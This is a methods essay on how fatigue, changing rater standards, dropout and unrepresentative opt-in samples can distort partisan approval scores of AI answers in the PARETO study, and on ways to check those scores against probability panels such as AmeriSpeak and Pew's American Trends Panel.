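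Other raters click the same scale point all the way down the page, agreeing both that an answer is fair and that it is biased against them. Choosing "neither agree nor disagree" every time pulls a side's approval score toward 0.50. Comments also get shorter, which doesn't change the scores, but the evaluator can take it as a sign that effort is falling. PARETO's minimum of 60 characters, about one short sentence, limits how short they can get. Some raters close the page before finishing. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) list similar symptoms from earlier research on long online surveys, including more "don't know" answers, more dropouts and more skipped questions near the end.

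Speed alone is a poor sign of fatigue. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that people sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets, probably because they were learning the task. A rater who finishes the fourth AI answer faster than the first may just be more familiar with the interface.

### Habits and changing standards

People who rate for a living may skim from the first answer onward. Comparing their early and late ratings would miss this, because their effort would be equally low throughout. An evaluator can look for it by comparing raters who have completed many studies with those who have completed few. Experienced survey-takers gave more valid responses in the nine-source comparison, so experience doesn't necessarily make ratings worse.

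Raters' standards can also rise over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share also rose when they compared voters' later votes with their own earlier ones. But new visitors arrived with higher standards too, so fatigue can't fully explain the rise.

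These votes come closest to an approval test, because people judged whether AI answers were acceptable. However, they wrote their own prompts on any subject, and nobody grouped them by political side. Once a person had voted at least ten times, their later votes were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers, though people who keep voting may have been stricter from the start.

If an evaluator recruits one side in May and the other in August, a change in raters' standards could look like a political gap. PARETO's conservatives-only relaunch came within days, so any such effect should be tiny there. An evaluator who repeats a test every few months can include some old answers each time and subtract the change in those answers' scores from the new results. When Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to estimate the drift and removed it, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points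 a month.

### Experiments on length and order

None of the experiments described here varied the length of a political approval test. They cover ordinary surveys, opinions on policy, and checking or labeling text, so they show how fatigue might affect an approval test, but not by how much.

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and put its blocks of questions in random order, so the same question came early for some people and late for others. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of those told 10 minutes started the survey, compared with 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. Answers to questions placed later were faster, shorter and more uniform. The stated length can therefore skew a sample before anyone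 gets tired, if the people it puts off differ from the rest of their side.

Hanson and colleagues tested 50-minute and 35-minute versions of the European Social Survey in Austria in 2021. The shorter version got slightly more responses, but its data were not clearly better. Both versions are far longer than a typical approval test, so this is weak evidence about cutting a task from 18 answers to four. But it counts against assuming that every extra minute harms the data.

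Writing explanations adds time and may also change opinions. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 people on Connect to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs (*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*). Everyone earned $3, but the median time ranged from under 7 minutes for multiple-choice questions to 14.5 minutes for a version that began with an AI interviewer. People who got an interviewer rated their satisfaction only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the true difference could be zero.

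People who chose a position and then explained it to the interviewer gave slightly more extreme answers when asked again. On immigration, the shift was 0.064 on a measure that could range from −3 to 3. These opinions were about policies, not AI answers, but it still seems wise to collect an approval rating before asking for a comment. PARETO put the approval statement above the comment box on the same screen.

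Extra work does more harm when it follows only one kind of response. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong figures. This task is only similar to rating AI outputs, but requiring a comment only after low ratings would give tired raters a reason to approve. PARETO avoided this by asking for a comment after every answer.

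The order of questions can matter even when raters aren't tired. According to *Annotation Sensitivity*, people labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came before one about offensive language, but 39.3% when it came after. PARETO shuffled its statements about each answer, which spreads such effects evenly. The quality of the previous answer may matter less, since seeing a stronger model in one comparison on Chatbot Arena didn't make voters harsher in the next.

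Without random assignment, fatigue is hard to separate from other changes. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labeled tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, for about ten weeks. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last, and two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Both changes look like fatigue, but part of the decline in agreement may be due to scheduling. The students spread the later batches over more days as their coursework piled up, and agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, compared with 0.65 when the labels came more than a day apart.

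### Comparing two workloads

PARETO's raters each read four answers of about 150 words. For each answer, they stated a position on the issue, rated seven statements (28 in all) and wrote a comment. The team estimated from its pilots that the task would take 10 minutes and told raters 12 in the consent form, or 2.5 to 3 minutes per answer. Members of two German online panels told Revilla and Hoehne that the ideal survey takes 10 to 15 minutes, so PARETO's length seems comfortable.

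The 2025 party test by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall gave each person more items to judge than PARETO did. The Polarization Research Lab's totals work out to about 18 assessments per respondent, each a head-to-head comparison of two models. A comparison may take less effort than PARETO's seven ratings and a comment, so 18 assessments aren't necessarily 4.5 times the work of four PARETO answers. But if every comparison used two new answers of PARETO's length, each person would have read 36 answers, which would take about 22 minutes at 250 words a minute.

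To see how the number of items could matter, suppose two sides truly differ by 0.20 in their approval of an answer, and each further item costs 2% of that difference. The gap is 0.200 on the first item, 0.196 on the second and 0.192 on the third. If each item costs a share d of the true gap, the average over n items is

measured gap = true gap × (1 − d(n − 1)/2)

| Items per rater | Average gap | Gap on the last item | Raters needed for 7,200 readings |
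|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.194 | 0.188 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.164 | 720 |
| 18 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 400 |

If fatigue reduces the gap by an assumed 2% per item, the average gap shrinks by 3% over four items and by 17% over 18. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which models tired annotators, found no measured rate for how fatigue affects performance and had to assume one. Its example is a 2% loss at each stage of a working day. At 0.5% per item, the average gap over 18 items would still be about 0.19.

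### When one side tires faster

Fatigue shrinks the gap between two sides' ratings when it affects both equally, but it can also create a gap when one side tires faster. Suppose both sides would rate a balanced answer 0.70 if they were fresh. Side A stays fresh through 18 answers. Side B's raters find the task more tedious, and with each answer after the first, their scores move 2% of the original distance toward the neutral midpoint of 0.50. On average they keep 83% of that distance, so side B scores 0.50 + 0.83 × 0.20 = 0.666. The evaluator measures a gap of 0.034 that comes entirely from fatigue.

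The same fatigue can hide a real gap. If side A's true score is 0.66 and side B's is 0.70, the measured gap is 0.006 instead of 0.04. If each person gave four answers, side B would score 0.694, so the error would be only 0.006 in either example.

Shuffling the answers spreads the error from fatigue across them but doesn't remove it. Suppose answers X and Y both have a true gap of 0.20 between the two sides' ratings, the sides tire equally, and everyone reads X first and Y eighteenth. X's measured gap is 0.200 and Y's is 0.132, so Y looks more balanced. Shuffling gives each an average gap of 0.166, which makes the comparison between X and Y fair but leaves both gaps too small. If only one side tires, a well-liked answer will still score too low with that side after shuffling.

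### A proposal for auditing raters' states

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such changes. Their subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They write the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ as

σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s))

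Here r is how good an answer seems to a rater in state s, which includes mood and attention, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Developers rarely measure s, so their data combine choices that people made in many different states.

If raters' states vary independently around a stable norm, their effects average out as the data grow. If most raters are tired most of the time, the effect of fatigue remains, and more labels only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Shared conditions, such as a common deadline, can also push many raters in the same direction. Checks for disagreement would then miss the problem, because the tired raters agree with one another.

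The proposal offers definitions, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measured effects. It is mainly about sustained stress among professional annotators, some of whom may also review disturbing material, so a ten-minute approval test is a much milder case. It is still a useful guide to what to record. Datasets usually lack raters' time on task, breaks, workload and earlier exposure to other material. An evaluator can log much of this with little effort and check whether each side's scores change with it.

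### What each precaution costs

Giving each rater fewer answers is the most reliable way to limit fatigue, but it requires more recruits, and each one has to read the consent form. If reading the form takes one minute and rating each answer takes 2.5 minutes, the form takes up 9% of a four-answer session but only 2% of an 18-answer session.

Dropping some comments may do less harm than dropping answers. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, explaining two opinions in writing added about two minutes, so PARETO's four comments may have taken a third of the session. An evaluator who mainly needs scores could ask each rater for one comment, on an answer chosen at random, but would lose many of the explanations for low ratings and some evidence for spotting fraud.

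Randomizing the order takes almost no effort and should be standard. For longer jobs, a balanced schedule can make each model appear equally often at each point in the session. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used such a schedule for people who spent about 60 hours each rating AI answers against reference answers. It also capped sessions at 60 ratings and told people to take breaks. These precautions are sensible, but the study didn't test longer sessions, so it isn't evidence that 60 is the right limit.

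With random order, the evaluator can also calculate the gap separately for the answers that people read first, second and so on. In PARETO, the 7,434 first readings would give about 465 per side for each kind of answer, if the sides are equal in size. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error for a gap would be about 0.03. That is precise enough to check whether GPT's gap of 0.12 already appears in first readings, but not to detect a loss of a few percent. The PARETO team's regression had no term for position, but anyone who knows the order in which each rater saw the answers could easily add one.

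Showing the same item twice measures consistency more directly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, hid 80 repeats among the items it gave two annotators. One annotator kept the same label on 61 and the other on 67. The second annotator's share of "annoying" labels jumped between two batches labeled on different days but stayed flat within each. The annotators were labeling text rather than rating their approval of it, but the method also applies to approval ratings.

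Repeating an answer in a four-answer task adds a quarter to the reading, and the rater will probably remember the first version. It would be better to give all raters one common answer at a random position and compare the ratings from those who saw it early with the ratings from those who saw it late. Common items are also useful when a company employs only a few raters. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that one professional reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations below another, so a change of staff could look like a change in the AI. It recommends giving part of every batch to two raters before reporting any trend.

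Pay should cover the time people need, as measured in a pilot. PARETO's time estimates differ by two minutes, which at $15 an hour comes to $0.50 per rater, or about $3,700 for the full sample. Higher pay may not make ratings more careful, since a performance bonus had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. But a task that takes longer than estimated underpays slow readers, and if one side has more of them, that side may lose more raters.

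Evaluators should publish how many people on each side started and how many finished. Suppose a quarter of one side quits, and those people would have rated an answer 0.40, while the rest rate it 0.60. The side's true score is 0.55, but the evaluator would report 0.60. To count dropouts by side, evaluators need to ask for people's positions on the issues at the start. PARETO asked for each position just before the answer on that issue and promised not to use partial responses. Its account of data quality gives no dropout count by side. Future consent forms could ask permission to keep the pages that dropouts completed.

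Dropout may be rare in short paid studies. Only 10 of the 2,253 people who began the survey by Austin and colleagues failed to finish. When dropout is common, showing items in random order helps researchers find the cause. *SurveyMan* (2014) notes that a cluster of dropouts at one position suggests that a survey is too long or pays too little, while a cluster at one question suggests a problem with that question. If many people quit when they reach the abortion answer, wherever it appears, a shorter session won't solve the problem.

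### Short tasks and scarce groups

Short tasks need more raters, which is a problem when one side is hard to recruit. PARETO could have collected its 29,736 readings from 1,652 people instead of 7,434 if each person had read 18 answers. It reserved 45% of places for conservatives, so it would have needed about 740 of them instead of 3,350, and might not have needed to raise their pay.

Ratings from the same person aren't independent. If two ratings by one person have a correlation of ρ, then N ratings, with n from each person, are worth about N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating a side's average. Suppose ρ is 0.3 because some people rate every answer generously. With 400 raters, four answers each give 1,600 ratings, worth about 840 independent ones. Eighteen answers each give 7,200 ratings, worth about 1,180. That is 4.5 times the work for only about 40% more information about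 the side's approval. Longer sessions are more useful for ranking answers, because a rater's general generosity cancels out.

Recruiting more people from a scarce group may also make the sample more typical of that side. But if only 100 members can be reached, the evaluator may have to accept longer sessions. Splitting the work over two days could reduce participation. In one experiment that Hanson and colleagues cite, a 30-minute survey got a higher response rate when given all at once than when split into two 15-minute parts.

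The other side should then get sessions of the same length. Suppose both sides truly score an answer 0.70 and tire at the 2% rate, but the scarce side rates 18 answers per person and the other side rates four. Their measured scores would be 0.666 and 0.694, a false gap of 0.028. If the evaluator can afford longer sessions only for the scarce side, they can shuffle the answers, calculate the gap from each person's first four ratings, and use the scarce side's later ratings only to rank answers within that side.

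## Checking the scores against a probability survey

Honest, attentive and well-rested raters can still differ from the rest of their side. To measure the difference, an evaluator has to show the same AI answers to people who didn't volunteer to rate them. A probability panel is the most practical way to reach such people.

### How a probability panel finds its members

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes how the center recruits its American Trends Panel. Researchers draw addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers nearly every home in the country, then mail invitations to them. Only people who are invited can join, and those who do take occasional surveys online. Pew then weights the answers, and for a 2021 comparison of six samples it used 12 variables, including volunteering, voter registration, internet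 use, religion and party.

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, makes an extra effort to recruit reluctant people for its AmeriSpeak panel. It first sends letters and makes calls, typically offering $5 up front and $20 for joining, and about 6% of people join. It then picks a random subset of those who didn't, offers them $10 and another $50 for joining, and sends interviewers to their doors. About 28% of the subset join. Because the subset is random, it can represent everyone who didn't join at first, so the recruitment rate is roughly 6% + 94% × 28% = 32%. But only 34% of the members invited to an average survey complete it. The respondents therefore represent about 11% of the people NORC set out to reach, and fewer once some members quit.

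In a set of AmeriSpeak studies from 2017 to 2020, 33% of the reluctant members, who joined only after the second attempt to recruit them, had a bachelor's degree, compared with 40% of those who joined at the first invitation. Earlier research on the panel found that reluctant members were also more moderate and somewhat more conservative. An approval test on a crowdwork platform is likely to miss many people like them.

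Panel members also take surveys repeatedly. As of 2023, the median AmeriSpeak member who joined at the first invitation had belonged for 4.3 years. These members have had far less practice than the heavy Prolific users who had made about 1,750 submissions in three years, but still an unusual amount.

Random selection doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In 2016, Pew Research Center's *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* compared the randomly recruited American Trends Panel with nine opt-in samples, and the panel ranked fifth of the ten. Its average error was the lowest on subjects unrelated to politics and civic life, at 4.1 percentage points, but essentially tied for the highest on political and civic subjects, at 13.4 points. The center had recruited the panel at the end of a 20-minute telephone survey about politics, which probably put off people who found politics dull. The center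 later switched to recruiting by address, began weighting for volunteering and religion, and retired some members from overrepresented groups.

### Accuracy against known figures

The center tested the rebuilt panel in summer 2021 and published the results in 2023. It gave one questionnaire to 29,937 US adults, about 5,000 from each of six sources. Three were probability panels that recruited by address. The other three were opt-in sources, made up of a marketplace, a single company's panel, and a blend of the two. All three opt-in samples had quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education, and the researchers weighted all six samples the same way.

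They then compared the results with 28 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys. If 47% of voters chose a candidate and the estimate from a sample is 42%, the error is 5 points. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The group rows use the 25 benchmarks available for groups.

| | Opt-in samples | Probability panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Ages 18–29 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
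| Ages 30–64 | 7.5 | 1.7–2.6 |
| Ages 65 and over | 2.6 | 1.7–2.6 |
| Hispanic | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 5.8 | 1.7–2.6 |
| High school education or less | 6.8 | 3.6 |

Opt-in respondents aged 65 and over were nearly as accurate as the probability panels, while the youngest were four times worse. Pew Research Center attributes much of the difference to bogus respondents. Only 0.1% of US adults received at least three of the four benefits the survey asked about (food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation), but 6–9% of each opt-in sample claimed to, as did 15–18% of opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30. The survey asked for year of birth with a drop-down menu that listed recent years first, so careless respondents had to scroll less to give their age as 25 than as 70.

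If false answers caused most of the error, an opt-in source with careful raters should have an error well below 5.8 points. But careful raters can still be untypical, and the 2021 comparison can't fully separate that problem from false answers. The 5.8 figure is also not a reliable estimate of PARETO's error, because the center kept the suppliers anonymous and its descriptions of them don't match a crowdwork platform like Prolific.

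Weighting doesn't reliably correct the errors of the groups where they are largest. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024), which starts from the 2021 comparison, notes that some groups' answers in opt-in surveys remained highly biased even after weighting.

A sample's accuracy on one subject is also weak evidence of its accuracy on another. Pew Research Center found that all six samples came close to the true 2020 vote shares, including opt-in samples that overstated food stamp use by an average of 16 points. The probability panels overstated turnout by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point. An accurate split between Trump and Biden voters therefore doesn't prove that a sample's approval scores are right.

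The center reported errors by age, education, and race and ethnicity, but not by party or ideology, which matter more for an approval test. In the nine-source comparison, every source was further from its benchmark for Republicans, so that comparison is a better guide to how the two sides might differ.

### What published polls can already check

An evaluator can compare raters' positions on the issues with national polls without collecting new data. In PARETO, about 1,490 people stated a position on each issue, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of about 3 points, so a difference of more than 4 points between the raters and the poll is probably not due to chance.

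Comparing the raw shares would be misleading because the team set quotas by ideology. If PARETO has more union opponents than a national poll, that may be because 45% of its places went to conservatives. It is better to compare people of the same ideology, for instance the shares of self-described conservatives who approve of unions in PARETO and in the poll. With about 670 conservatives per issue, PARETO's margin of error is just under 4 points, and the poll's will usually be larger, so this check will find only big differences.

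Checking the scores against a probability survey works better for some issues than for others. Stray and colleagues took their question on labor unions from a series that pollsters have asked since 1940, most recently in 2025. For birthright citizenship, they list two polls from 2025 with nearly the same wording as their own. But their child labor question comes from a poll of Iowans and their carbon tax question from a poll of Californians. The affirmative action question they matched was asked from 1995 to 2000, and the closest match on police funding dates from 2020. A mismatch on any of these last four issues could reflect the place or the year instead of the raters.

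A match with the survey shows that the sides are about the right size, but their members may still be atypical. The evaluator can learn more by asking how strongly people hold their positions. Pew Research Center's 2024 question on mass deportations let people favor or oppose them strongly or somewhat, whereas PARETO's version offered only two positions. With all four options, an evaluator could check whether too few of a platform's opponents of mass deportations oppose them strongly. Such a skew could reverse the ranking of a balanced answer and a one-sided one.

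Researchers have to make any comparison with a probability survey before they weight the rater sample on the same question. As Pew Research Center points out, once a survey designer adjusts a sample to match a variable, the survey no longer measures that variable. The weighting would guarantee that the sample agrees with the polls, so the agreement would prove nothing.

None of this checks the approval scores themselves. Government surveys record who receives food stamps, but no official source records what voucher opponents think of GPT's paragraph on vouchers. The only way to get a benchmark for approval of a particular AI answer is to have a probability sample rate that answer.

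### How much of a score is noise

Before looking for skew, an evaluator needs to know how much of a score could be luck. The margin of error for an approval gap is

1.96 × s × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

where s is the standard deviation of ratings within a side and n_A and n_B are the numbers of readings on the two sides. The table applies this to PARETO, with sides of equal size and an assumed standard deviation of 0.30, slightly more than one step on the rating scale.

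| What the gap describes | Readings | Readings per side | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 19 | 9 | 0.27 |
| One kind of answer on one issue | 186 | 93 | 0.09 |
| One kind of answer over all 20 issues | 3,717 | 1,859 | 0.02 |

The gap for a single answer would have to exceed a full step on the scale to stand out from noise, so it is nearly useless. Over all 20 issues, GPT's gap of 0.12 is far outside the margin of error, while the balanced answer's gap of 0.01 can't be distinguished from zero.

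Results for single issues are less certain. Both answers' gaps on an issue are noisy, and the difference between them has a margin of error of about 0.12, so many of the 20 maximum equal approval answers could change if the team repeated the study with new raters. The overall pattern is more reliable, because each of the eight kinds of answer would win 2.5 issues on average if all were equally good, and the balanced answer's 12 wins are unlikely to be due to luck.

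The finding that every issue has an answer above 0.60 on both sides is also less certain than it looks. Each side's score for one kind of answer on one issue has a margin of error of about 0.06, and the highest of eight noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. The balanced answer averages 0.68 and 0.69 on the two sides, so it is probably well above 0.60 on most issues. On the hardest ones, such as abortion, even the best answer could score below 0.60 if the study were repeated.

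These margins also assume that every reading is independent. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when evaluators ignore that the same person rates many items. They simulated two AI models by repeatedly sampling real ratings of how safe or toxic texts were. The first model matched the human ratings, and the second did too, except that the researchers randomly altered 30% of its responses. They then asked how many ratings a test needed to show that the first model was better.

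In one of the paper's datasets, all 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings and one common measure of accuracy, the p-value was 0.019 when the test didn't account for which rater gave each rating, and 0.045 when it did. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference this large if the two models were equally good, so a lower value looks more convincing.) In another dataset, where people rated comments in batches of 20, accounting for the rater raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on that measure and from 500 to 1,000 on some others. The paper recommends having more people rate each item.

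PARETO's design mostly avoids this problem. Each person read only one answer per issue, so the ratings behind a single-issue score all come from different people. Across all 20 issues, some people read the same kind of answer more than once. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, these repeats widen the margin by about 5% at most, which leaves it at 0.02. In their regression, Stray and colleagues also allowed for similarities among ratings by the same person and among ratings of the same question.

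Recruiting more raters would shrink these margins of error but would not remove any skew within each side. Halving the margin for the overall gap would take almost 30,000 raters, nearly a third of Prolific's active US pool.

### Putting the same answers to both samples

A paired test, in which a probability sample and an opt-in sample rate the same AI answers, would measure the skew directly. A limited search found no published study that has done this with opposed political groups.

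The closest existing check is probably the virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) held with the Habermas Machine. Its 200 demographically representative members met for an hour a week over three weeks to discuss nine questions, including Brexit and immigration. Tessler and colleagues report that the members endorsed the AI's statements about as highly as people from a crowdsourcing platform had. This is encouraging, but each small group rated statements drafted from its own members' opinions, so the two samples never judged the same texts. People willing to attend three sessions on politics also aren't typical of the public.

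Other studies either collect ratings of AI outputs or compare two samples, but don't do both. PsyPost's *Voters find AI generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* describes an experiment in which 948 British adults judged real and AI-written answers to political questions. It calls the sample representative, but that doesn't establish that the participants were drawn at random. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to two samples, but both were opt-in, and the questions were about AI in general.

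A paired test needs only a small share of the answers used in the larger test. The evaluator should choose them before seeing any panel results, and include answers that scored close together and at least one that argues for a single side. Both samples should see the same screens and statements in the same weeks, rate the same number of answers, and get the same attention checks. Otherwise, a difference between the samples could come from the news or from fatigue. The evaluator then weights each side in each sample to the same population totals and compares the scores.

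Suppose 1,500 members of a probability panel each rate four answers, drawn from GPT's defaults, Claude's defaults and the balanced answers. That gives 6,000 ratings, or about 1,000 per side for each kind of answer. The Prolific scores in the table are PARETO's averages, and the panel scores are invented.

| | GPT default | Claude default | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative side, Prolific | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
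| Conservative side, panel | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Liberal side, Prolific | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Liberal side, panel | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gap, Prolific | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gap, panel | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

In this example, each side ranks the three kinds of answer in the same order in both samples, so the Prolific rankings are correct. But the Prolific sample overstates approval by 0.05 or 0.06 on the conservative side and by only 0.02 on the liberal side, so it understates every gap between the sides by 0.03 or 0.04. The balanced answer still has the smallest gap, but GPT's default leans further toward the liberal side than the published score suggests.

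The panel's gaps have margins of error of about 0.03, after accounting for people who rate the same kind of answer twice. On one kind of answer alone, the 0.04 difference between the two samples' gaps would barely exceed their combined margin of error. A similar shift on all three kinds would be much harder to attribute to chance.

The evaluator can use these differences, drawn from the panel's 6,000 readings, to correct the scores of a much larger set of answers that the panel never saw. On average, the panel's scores are 0.057 lower on the conservative side and 0.02 lower on the liberal side. Gemini's default scored 0.62 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side in PARETO, so its corrected scores are about 0.56 and 0.67, and the gap between them grows from 0.07 to about 0.11.

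This works only if the skew on Gemini's answers resembles the skew on the others. The evaluator can test that by leaving out one kind of answer and predicting its score from the others. GPT's and Claude's defaults both scored 0.06 lower with the panel's conservatives. Applying that difference to the balanced answer predicts a score of 0.62, and the panel gave it 0.63. If the prediction had been off by 0.05, each kind of answer would need its own correction. One-sided answers are the most likely to have a different skew, because firm and loose partisans react to them so differently.

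Simply merging the two samples would be a worse use of the panel. PARETO has about 1,860 readings per side for each kind of answer, so merging them with the panel's 1,000 would leave 65% of the skew in place. An error of 0.06 would shrink only to 0.04, whereas the panel's score alone has a margin of error of 0.02.

Merging can still help with small groups. Suppose the panel supplies only 20 readings from a minority and Prolific supplies 200, with a skew of 0.03. The panel's score alone would typically be off by about 0.07, and the merged score by about half that. Similarly, according to slides from Pew Research Center, whether a combined design reduces error may depend on the group.

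The panel is a better reference than Prolific, but it can also be biased. If people who join surveys like careful two-sided writing more than people who refuse all surveys, both samples will overrate the balanced answer and the paired test won't detect the bias. AmeriSpeak allows a partial check, because NORC knows which members joined only after a second, more expensive attempt to recruit them. If those members rate the balanced answer lower than other members do, people who never joined may well rate it lower still.

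The main obstacle is price, which academics may be able to avoid. Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a program funded by the National Science Foundation, has run peer-reviewed survey experiments for free, typically on AmeriSpeak. An experiment that randomly assigns AI answers to conservatives and liberals is the sort of study it was set up to support.

### Why comparisons between answers travel better

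When raters are randomly assigned answers to score, comparing the answers is an experiment, and a rater's general generosity cancels out. The strongest evidence that such results hold for people less eager to take surveys comes from 50 survey experiments run on the AmeriSpeak panel between 2017 and 2020, 29 of them in political science. Researchers used records of how each participant had joined the panel to calculate each experiment's effect separately for eager and reluctant members. The two sets of effects were nearly identical on average. A line fitted through the 50 pairs had a slope of 1.05, where 1 would mean that effects were equally large in both groups. Only four experiments showed a detectable difference between the groups' effects, not many more than chance would produce.

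A relative of the selection-bias formula explains why. The bias in an average effect is

ρ × σ_π × σ_τ

Here σ_π measures how much people differ in their relative chance of taking part, σ_τ measures how much the effect differs from person to person, and ρ is the correlation between the two. If an edit to an AI answer changes everyone's approval by the same amount, σ_τ is zero and even a very unrepresentative sample gives the right result. With σ_π = 1, the bias is only 0.01 when σ_τ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.1, but it rises to 0.09 when σ_τ = 0.30 and ρ = 0.3, which is larger than most of the differences in PARETO.

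PARETO's conservative raters scored the balanced answer 0.08 higher than GPT's default answer, and that comparison probably holds fairly well beyond the people recruited, even if both scores are too high.

### Why this is weaker for differences between sides

An evaluator can randomly assign answers to raters but can't randomly assign the raters' political positions. The approval gap compares two groups who joined the platform for their own reasons, so if raters on one side are unusually generous, the comparison doesn't cancel that out.

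Measuring changes in the gap avoids that problem, because a constant amount of generosity on either side cancels out. For example, replacing GPT's default with the balanced answer raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by 0.03, so the gap narrowed by 0.11. But this figure depends on how differently the two sides react to the same change, and the evidence that effects generalize across samples comes mostly from experiments in which people reacted alike. In 38 of the 50 AmeriSpeak experiments, a general test detected no variation in the effect from person to person. In PARETO, by contrast, replacing the balanced answer with the conservative argument raised approval by 0.06 on one side and lowered it by 0.21 on the other.

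Because the evaluator scores each side separately, differences between the sides would matter little on their own, but people within a side also react differently. If the people on one side who object to seeing the other's case at all are less likely to join Prolific, σ_τ and ρ are both well above zero for their side, and its reaction to a balanced answer will look too favorable.

The AmeriSpeak study checked 20 subgroups and found no clear evidence that effects differed between eager and reluctant members within them. But the results for small subgroups were imprecise. Among independents, effects looked about 50% larger for reluctant members, though this estimate was extremely uncertain. The "welfare" experiment in the nine-source comparison is a more direct warning, because only the more representative samples showed how much its effect varied by party.

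Differences between sides are also harder to measure precisely. On one issue in PARETO, the margin of error is about 0.09 for one side's preference between two kinds of answer, but about 0.12 for the change in the gap between the sides. Reducing the larger margin to 0.09 would take twice as many raters. An evaluator who can afford only a small probability panel should therefore use it for a few answers pooled over many issues. The evaluator should focus on the gap between the sides, because opt-in raters are hardest to trust there and a correction is most likely to change the result.
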